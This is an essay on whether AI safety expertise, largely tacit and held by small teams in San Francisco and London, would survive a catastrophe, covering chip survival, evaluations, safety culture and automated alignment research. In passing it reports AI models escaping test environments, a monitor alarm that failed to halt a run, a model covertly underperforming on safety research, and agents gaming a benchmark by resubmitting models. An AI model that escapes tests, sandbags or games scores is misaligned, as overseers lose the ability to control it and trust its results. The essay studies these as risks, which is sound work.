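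BCG and SIA estimated that replacing the factories of Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND report, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough capacity. They called their assumptions about equipment, permits and the labour market optimistic. In a crisis simulation they ran, participants from government and industry underestimated both the cost of new factories and the difficulty of finding enough trained people to run them.

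The 15-year figure covers the loss of people as well as factories. The essay that gives the 20-month figure also links to a prediction that microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The prediction comes from a 2022 newsletter's introduction to an interview with two semiconductor specialists. The newsletter gives no calculation, but says that engineering know-how would take decades to regain. One of the specialists worked for SIA, the trade association behind the three-year estimate. He thought that new factories would take a few years, that nobody could guarantee good yields when they opened, and that without Taiwan's engineers the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind. So the same association is a source for both a short estimate and a long one, and they differ mainly in whether anyone knows how to run the factories.

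Patel and colleagues go further and say that restoring advanced logic production from zero would take decades, but they don't show how they reached that estimate either. I would put more weight on the shorter estimates for a war confined to Taiwan, because the Arizona plant now works and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that the United States, Europe and Japan would all have leading-edge factories by 2032. If Taiwan's engineers died or could no longer work, a decade seems more plausible than three years.

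All of these estimates assume that the rest of the world carries on, with ASML still shipping machines, Japanese companies still making chemicals, and investors able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. After a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic, none of that would be safe to assume, and even 15 years could be too low an estimate.

### How long would existing chips last?

Existing chips would still work if the factories were destroyed. If these chips last long enough, survivors could use AI well before anyone makes a new one.

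Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 gives some idea of how often AI chips fail. Over 54 days, training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta blamed 148 of these stops on faulty chips and 72 on the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 per cent of these chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year.

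| Years after the disaster | Chips still working, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 62,000 |
| 10 | about 39,000 |
| 20 | about 15,000 |

This assumes a steady loss of 9 per cent a year, which could be too high or too low. Some of Meta's faulty chips probably worked again after a restart or a repair, and survivors could run their chips more gently and take parts from broken servers. But failures tend to become more common as equipment wears out, and a chip is useless once its power supply or cooling has failed and nobody can replace it. Servers may run for longer than the five or six years over which large technology companies typically spread their cost in their accounts, because that period is a guess about when newer ones will be worth buying.

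Most of the chips would at least be fairly new. If a company's computing power grows 3.4-fold in a year, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old at any time.

That growth would almost stop. Another online essay, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the...*, considers the made-up companies in AI 2027, a scenario about the near future. It assumes that the United States and China would have only the chips they make themselves, a tenth or less of the former world supply, and that American AI companies would receive new chips 12 to 18 times more slowly. By its formula, a company on course to grow 3.4-fold in the next year would grow by only 13 to 20 per cent. The essay doesn't account for chips that break. If 9 per cent broke each year, the losses would cancel about half of that growth or more.

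Even the 20-year figure in the table is plenty for running existing models. One server can hold a large model, and if it breaks, the others keep working. Training is more fragile because all the chips work on the same job. Meta's run stopped about once every three hours, even with new hardware and a full staff to fix it. But after ten years, a site that started with 100,000 chips would still have more than twice as many as Meta used. If the network and power supply also held up, a competent team could train another model the size of Meta's. Developing much better models would be harder, since companies have relied on getting far more chips every year.

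Survivors might also manage with worse chips. In 2019 less than 5 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity was for chips below 10 nanometres, according to the Hoover Institution, so the older and easier techniques are much more widely known. Yadav and Reason thought developers could train leading models on older kinds of chips, at up to 20 times the cost. Chinese companies already make their own AI chips, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick described in 2025 as slower and less efficient than Nvidia's and hard to produce in large numbers. A society that had lost TSMC's skills but kept some of these factories could continue to build AI, though slowly and at great expense.

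## Which parts of AI safety are not written down, and who holds them?

The second step of the argument is that AI safety depends more on tacit knowledge than capabilities do, and the third is that small teams hold this knowledge. Neither claim is obvious, because people who work on safety have written a great deal.

| Written record | What a reader can learn from it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
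| Research papers and online posts | Methods, results and arguments | Failed attempts, and which results experts distrust |
| Evaluation software | How to run and score a test | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Model specifications | How a developer wants its models to behave | How to train a model that behaves that way |
| Company safety frameworks | Which abilities count as dangerous, and what safeguards they call for | How managers apply the rules when a launch is due |
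| System cards (safety reports that come out with new models) | What the company tested and found | The debates inside the company about what the results meant |
| Weights | The model's trained behaviour, by running it | Why it behaves that way, and when it would stop |

This record is growing fast. An online tracker that sorts papers from large machine-learning conferences lists 2,328 on safety. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers per year rose more than 100-fold, and their share of all accepted papers more than 25-fold.

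Some of it is also ready to use, such as Inspect, free, open-source software for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles each task, including which tools it can use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect runs the test and logs what the model did. Anyone can download it along with many ready-made tests, so a competent programmer who found a copy after a disaster could repeat old tests on a surviving model.

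The weights complicate the argument because they also store the results of training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so anyone who saves a finished model also saves some alignment. People who have the weights can undo such training, as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. But survivors who ran an old model unchanged would get roughly the behaviour its developers gave it. They would need their own safety know-how if they trained a new model or used the old one for something its developers never tested.

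### Evaluation practice

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network. The evaluator builds an imitation network, gives the model hacking tools, and lets it try 50 times. The model fails every time.

Textbooks cover the statistics. If a model fails *n* independent attempts out of *n*, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 6 per cent here. But that figure applies only to this set-up. If one of the tools returns garbled text, the model might succeed 80 per cent of the time once somebody fixes it, and running the broken version another thousand times wouldn't reveal this. The evaluator has to read the logs and work out why the model failed. It may have misunderstood the tool, refused to try, run out of time, or lacked the ability.

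METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published guidance on separating failures that better tools or prompts would fix from those that reflect a real limit in the model. The guidance helps, but evaluators must still judge how many fixes to try before concluding that the model can't do the task. Success can also mislead, because the model may have found the answer in a file that the evaluator forgot to remove.

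The imitation network also has to stop the model from getting out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Few organisations have more experience of testing powerful models, so the failures suggest that even the experts didn't know everything a safe test requires. METR investigated the OpenAI incident and published an account, so some of what they learned is now written down. When somebody forgets a habit that nobody had noticed, such as always checking one particular setting, people can find out that it matters and add it to a checklist.

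People learn to evaluate models mainly by doing it, which requires a model worth testing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher Krueger describes a widespread feeling that anyone who wants to work on the best models has to join a company. The feeling is only partly justified, since some company employees have little more access than academics do. After a disaster, a shortage of teachers might be a bigger problem than access. If open weights survived, a newcomer could practise on a powerful model, make mistakes and read the logs. Laboratories trying to build a TEA laser were worse off, because they could see a working one only by visiting it. Evaluation therefore looks like the part of safety that capable newcomers could most easily teach themselves, although they might take years to discover the rarer ways a test can go wrong.

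### Research taste

Suppose a team trains a model to stop lying, and it then lies much less in tests. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests and lie less in them. The team could build on the method or look for a flaw in it. David Robinson, who until recently led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, doubts that existing tests can identify a model's real intentions, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), 华尔街见闻's Chinese retelling of his resignation essay. A researcher with good taste would have a sense of which explanation was more likely and which small experiment would help to settle the question.

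Newcomers have written guides to the field. One annual review of technical AI safety organises about 800 links by research area and includes the standard criticisms of each approach. The reviewers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint site and every post on the field's main forum. But they spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the areas. A reader would learn what people have tried and what critics think of it, but would still have to decide what to work on.

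The best-known evidence that much of the field's thinking is unwritten is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews published by the research group FAR AI. The interviewer wanted to learn how experts think AI could go wrong and what they would do about it, and the literature wasn't enough because many ideas "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices. The interviewer had a list of topics but let the conversations wander, and the write-up is explicitly not a scientific survey.

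The interviews were about opinions on strategy, such as whether the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. These opinions were unwritten but not hard to write down, since the interviewer could get them by asking. In Collins's terms, they are closer to concealed knowledge than to the habits that experts don't notice. The seventeen interviews put part of the field's private thinking into a public document, and more interviews would presumably preserve more of it.

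The interviews also showed that experts disagree more than outsiders might think, including on many important questions. If respected researchers have opposite views about what matters, at least some of them have poor taste, and losing their judgement would matter less than it seems. Capabilities researchers can check their hunches by training the model and seeing whether its score goes up. Safety researchers often want to know how a much more powerful model would behave, and they may wait years to find out whether a method works on it. One commenter in an online discussion of hiring said newcomers should know that mainstream experimental work offers more feedback than theory does, and has more money and people. So good taste is probably harder to acquire and recognise in safety than in capabilities, though researchers have begun to test for it, even in AI models.

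People usually learn this unwritten skill from someone more experienced. MATS, a training programme that began in Berkeley, places newcomers with established researchers for a few months. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) recalls that his manager at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, who has spent almost a decade on these problems. Because such mentoring is common, the field has had little reason to find out whether people could learn the skill alone. Mentoring is also a convenient way to train and select people, so its use doesn't prove that the skill is impossible to learn without it.

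Safety researchers also have particular reasons not to write up their work. Transformer reports that many who think human-level AI is close are reluctant to write papers because they don't think they have time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at the company on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Secrecy and haste affect capabilities research too, and its secrets are worth more money. But survivors could make up for a missing training trick by using more computation, and it is less clear what could replace a missing warning about a safety method.

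A disaster in 2026 would destroy only partial methods and half-formed judgements, because there is no finished solution for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for this. His colleague Samuel Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

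### Safety culture

Suppose a monitor flags a training run because the model seems to be probing a computer outside its test environment. Stopping the run would be expensive, and the alarm is probably false. A company's safety framework can specify who has the authority to stop the run, but that person may still hesitate, especially if colleagues have gotten into trouble for causing delays.

OpenAI seems to have had a similar case. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson described an incident in which the company's monitoring raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. According to 华尔街见闻, somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. A rule that the alarm must stop the run automatically would solve part of this problem, but somebody would still have to set the alarm's threshold and resist pressure to raise it after a few false alarms.

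Robinson's account is useful because he wrote so much of the codified part. He led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous abilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Even so, he thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by "trial and error", but that the failures this approach makes inevitable were becoming more serious as models improved. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

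When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt locked in a race. A safety culture therefore requires people both to understand the danger and to act on it, even when that means giving something up.

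These are the views of people who left, and those who stayed may see things differently. But if the critics are right, the argument has a problem, because a catastrophe can't destroy a safety culture that never formed. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. The people who best understand how to run a dangerous technology may work in aviation and nuclear power. They far outnumber AI safety researchers, and some would probably survive. They would know how to respond to a warning, though they wouldn't recognize the warning signs in an AI model.

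### How many people are there, and where?

One researcher estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical safety work, such as policy. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The researcher listed known safety organisations and added up their staff, which can easily miss people who do safety work in a company's ordinary product teams or at organisations that English-speaking researchers don't know about. The same researcher's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

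The technical field therefore doubled in three years, so at least half the people in it in 2025 had joined since 2022. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" there (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The headcount is consistent with two possibilities. Most safety work may take only a year or two to learn, in which case survivors could train replacements fairly quickly. Or the newcomers may depend on a few dozen veterans, in which case far fewer than 600 people hold the essential knowledge.

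There is no matching count for capabilities, but a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development allows a rough comparison. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, which is more people than the estimated size of the whole safety field a year earlier. Some signatories were presumably safety staff, and not all were researchers, but many other employees didn't sign. The people at these companies who know how to build AI systems probably outnumber those who work on making them safe several times over. But the core teams that train the best models are also small, as Lambert's account showed, so the third step of the argument also applies to part of capabilities.

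Small specialisms are more vulnerable than large ones, even if nothing about the work is tacit. Imagine, as before, a disaster in which each person has a one in ten chance of surviving. A specialism with 100 experts would have about ten left, and the chance of losing them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A specialism with ten experts would have one left on average, with a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of losing everyone. Since safety has fewer people than capabilities, it is likely to have more specialisms this small. The disaster would then do more damage to safety, even if it killed the same share of people in both fields.

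Many disasters would hit some places much harder than others, so it matters where safety researchers work. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and METR is across the bay in Berkeley. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are in London. The estimate of 600 isn't broken down by city, so the exact share in the Bay Area and London is uncertain. But destroying both would clearly remove a large part of the field, including the groups that share many of its unwritten ideas over lunch.

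Capabilities researchers at the same companies work in the same buildings and would die in the same attack. But China has several companies that can train models only a few months behind the best American ones. If a war destroyed San Francisco and London but spared those companies, capabilities research could continue there. Chinese researchers work on safety too, and counts based on English-language organisations may well miss some of them. Whether enough of them have the relevant experience may matter more to the argument than any difference between tacit and codified knowledge.

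### What happens when a safety team breaks up?

Safety teams can break up without a catastrophe, as several have at OpenAI. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web.

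Much of the Superalignment work soon continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and said his new team would continue the mission, including research on how weaker supervisors can train stronger models. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to the start-up Thinking Machines the following February. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines is a general AI company, so Schulman and Weng still have their skills but may not be using them for safety work.

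The Mission Alignment team is a weaker test. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The company said the members would do similar work in their new roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. If Platformer is right, the team may not have held much technical know-how.

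The seven at first stayed in the same company, where colleagues could still ask them questions. By August 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, Achiam had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, and Chloé Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist.

The resignations that got the most attention in 2026 are weaker evidence of lost safety skill than they might seem. Coxon, whose posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, had worked on how to train models, not on safety. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry altogether, so the industry lost capabilities know-how. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with some of his warnings but kept their jobs at Anthropic. Robinson left with long experience of how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release, though the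 framework and reports he worked on remain. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before his essay, and was about to join METR to work on independent checks of AI companies.

In these cases, teams scattered but their members survived. Anthropic began when a group of OpenAI staff quit in 2021, and it now has one of the largest concentrations of safety researchers. People who scatter in peacetime can move to an organisation that already has chips, models and money, and call their old colleagues when they get stuck. After a nuclear war, a researcher might be alive but 500 kilometres from the nearest colleague, with no telephone and a farm to run. A rescue plan could in principle bring such people back together if somebody knew who they were and could feed them, but it couldn't restore a team whose members had died.

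So the break-ups give an optimistic picture of how well a team's knowledge would survive a disaster. Even then, people who leave can take their skills, but they can't legally take unpublished results, internal tools or access to their former employer's private models. A new team may have to repeat work the old one had done, even under the same leader.

In October 2026 Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He urged those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies and join groups such as LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Bengio accepted that company staff have far more information and resources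 than outsiders, but he thought their safety work wasn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

The companies don't appear to have answered Bengio's letter directly, but their earlier statements give some idea of what they might say. Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and leading companies' chief executives had called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*. Bengio noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council a week earlier, but he thought they had done too little about it.

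If many people followed his advice, the field would be less concentrated in San Francisco and London, so a single attack would be less likely to destroy most of it. Researchers might also write more down, since non-profit groups have fewer trade secrets to protect. But those who moved would lose daily contact with the most powerful models, which now gives evaluators much of their practice. Those who stayed at the companies, where the next mistakes are most likely to happen, would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

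## Could AI models preserve the missing know-how?

An AI model might preserve a specialist's skill after the specialist dies. AI companies train their models on public text that includes much of the safety literature, and some models can already do parts of a safety researcher's job. If survivors could run a model that did the rest of that job, or taught newcomers to do it, losing the small teams would matter much less.

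### How a model could pick up unwritten skill

Language models learn by predicting text. Suppose an engineer changes a setting in a training program, and a colleague changes it back the next day with the note "unstable". Even if nobody has written a rule about the setting, a model trained on millions of such changes predicts better if it can tell which ones people will undo, so training pushes its weights towards something like the engineers' judgement. This could work even for habits the engineers never noticed, as long as those habits affect the recorded text.

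Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list code changes, experiment logs, emails and meeting notes among the places where models pick up such skill. They argue that people leave most of it undocumented because writing it up takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They worry that models learn bad habits along with good ones during training, and that nobody can check which is which. A coding assistant, for example, learns from clumsy workarounds as well as elegant solutions.

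Models can also learn from people's decisions. When management researchers asked eleven leading models to sort research proposals into four levels of quality, the models barely beat chance. Models trained further on journals' past decisions did better, even though editors have never managed to spell out their standards.

Other knowledge is never written down. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, point out that scientists seldom document failures and dead ends. They discuss them over lunch instead, and some of that knowledge is lost when a researcher leaves the laboratory. Mathematics is an exception, they write, and AI has done well there partly because mathematicians document so much of their work. AI safety work is less well documented. An evaluator who feels uneasy about a log, checks one setting and finds nothing wrong usually doesn't record the check,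 so a model can't learn the habit.

Collins and Thorne (2026) hold that scientific judgement depends on conversations within small groups of experts. If so, a model trained on publications learns the experts' conclusions but misses most of the conversations that produced them.

The opposing view is that models can hold tacit knowledge of their own. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka et al., 2026) discusses AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems. A network suggests steps, a proof checker accepts or rejects the result, and training on those results improves the network. The network learns which steps are worth trying without an expert passing that knowledge on, and nobody can put what it learned into words. But this depends on a reliable checker. Without one, a model has to rely much more on whatever people recorded.

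### Alignment failures that have a test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to fix ten alignment failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier methods, propose a method, write it up, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip and get a score. It would then share the result with the other four.

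The score came from three to five tests of the same failure. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another gives 40 per cent rather than 50, and making no progress on one test gives zero. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

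| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games the measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately "knows" to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
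| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from those 39 attempts.

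For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the AI closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by chance.

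Two smaller results matter more for survivors. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so they may not need an experienced researcher to guide them on this kind of task. But in a trial on sycophancy, leaving out the survey of earlier methods cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Although each condition was run only once, the drop suggests that anyone storing model weights for a disaster should store the safety literature with them.

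Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Survivors using an old model to help align a new one would be in a similar position. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit didn't look for other failures.

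In all of this work, the agents had a great advantage because a program could check fairly quickly whether an idea had worked. People had already chosen the failures, collected the tests and checked that the tests were sound, so the agents took over the part of the job that begins once a specialist has made the problem measurable. They would have no test for a failure that nobody had noticed, and could make far fewer attempts at fixing one that appears only after a model has worked for several days. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, also distinguishes problems that are easy to score from those that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

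The agents left an unusually good record. Each had to describe its method before seeing the result, so the failures are written up as fully as the successes. If AI agents do more of the research, less of the know-how may exist only in people's heads. But the record may be hard to use. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and reports that researchers who read the logs often came away with the wrong impression.

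### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, a skill that has no automatic score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

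The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. Every other model scored close enough to 50 per cent that it might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable.

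With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and probably more because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. That is too wide to rank the models, and a score slightly below 50 per cent could be due to chance. The gap between Fable 5 and the humans is probably real, since it is about two and a half standard errors by a simple calculation.

Much of that gap comes from 18 of the 92 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the other 74, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. On those 18, models tended to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. This looks more like a specific bias than a complete lack of judgement, and developers might be able to correct it.

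It is also unclear how good the researchers' own judgement was, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were more informative. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. This low agreement, like the disagreements in FAR AI's interviews, suggests that there may be less shared taste to lose than the argument assumes.

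If expert judgement depends on conversation, the researchers should have agreed more after talking. Agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose from 59 to 68 per cent among strongly confident judgements, but fell from 53 to 49 per cent across all judgements. Both changes could be due to chance, so they give Collins and Thorne's view little support.

The ratings could help train a later model, much as the journals' decisions did. Baig and colleagues share them with AI safety researchers on request, so there are presumably fewer copies than would be ideal for a disaster archive.

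### Would capabilities know-how survive better?

Models seem to have better taste in capabilities research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* measured taste by how much computation the experiments needed, so someone who reaches an expert's score with half the computation has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 relative to the best human attempt at each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the experts, though how much better is uncertain.

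The results on TasteVal and TASTE don't show that models have learned capabilities research but not safety research, because the two tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and can learn from its experiments, while in TASTE it has to choose between problems without feedback. Chen's agents did well on safety problems when they got feedback. Models also have trouble choosing problems in other fields. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on concrete approaches.

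Feedback therefore seems to matter more than the subject. Capabilities research still benefits more, because answers to most of its questions can be scored. AI companies have also put more effort into automating it, according to frmsaul. In an announcement quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), OpenAI compares the effect of GPT-6.2 Astra to giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer. That still falls short of replacing the researchers, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this work.

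Survivors with a model like these would have a useful assistant in both fields, but probably a better one for capabilities. Saving the best models could therefore leave safety know-how further behind capabilities, even though it would also help safety research.

### Could survivors trust the advice?

Survivors who train a new model might ask an old one whether the test results mean the new model is safe to use. Without specialists who know which parts of the answer to doubt, they would have to take much more of it on trust.

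There is already some reason for caution. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that OpenAI's model did worse on safety research without making this obvious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four earlier models, though two of them, both versions of Claude, often refused to help. Survivors would notice a refusal, but detecting hidden underperformance takes the evaluation skill they would have lost.

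A model can also give bad advice without sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI models doing safety research could assemble a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe. One reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent experts are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But if five copies of a model are each wrong just as often and always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look more certain than it is.

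Survivors could reduce this problem by comparing models from different companies, although models that learned from similar data may share some errors. They could also test an AI adviser on problems they already know the answer to, for example by training a small model to lie in certain situations and seeing whether the adviser detects it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith hopes that AI can do much of this kind of work, testing and improving the methods people use to check other research. Progress on measurable problems would then help with problems that are harder to measure.

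A model might also be more useful as a teacher than as a judge. It could give newcomers practice evaluations and explain common mistakes, and the newcomers could check much of its advice by running the tests. AI companies and safety institutes could try this now by giving some engineers a model and the written record, keeping them away from specialists for a few months, and asking specialists to assess their work afterward.

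## What happened when scientific communities lost their people?

The fourth step of the argument is that a catastrophe destroys or scatters teams more easily than it destroys every copy of a file. No disaster has yet hit AI research, but German science provides something close to an experiment. The Nazi government drove out many of the country's scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombers wrecked many of its laboratories in the 1940s. The two losses affected different departments, so we can compare how well each group recovered.

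### People and buildings

The economist Fabian Waldinger made this comparison in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), and a 2012 draft of the paper gives more detail. He used a directory of academics to identify the scientists in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of 35 German and Austrian universities at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, which gave him 105 departments and 5,716 scientists. For each date, he counted the papers that each department's members had published in leading journals over about five years.

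In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most professors. By 1940 the universities had lost 15 per cent of their physicists, 14 per cent of their chemists and 19 per cent of their mathematicians. Many were outstanding, and the dismissed physicists had earned 64 per cent of the citations to physics papers from 1928 to 1932. The losses varied a lot, even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians, about 10 per cent of its chemists and none of its physicists.

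The bombing, by contrast, was uneven because crews couldn't aim accurately. Allied planners never listed universities as targets, but bombs hit them anyway. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Whether a bomb fell on the physics building or the chemistry building was largely luck, which makes it easier to attribute a department's later troubles to the bombing rather than to problems it already had.

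In simplified form, Waldinger's equation is:

*Y*(*d*, *t*) = *a*(*d*) + *b*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) × *H*(*d*) + *k*(*t*) × *K*(*d*) + *ε*

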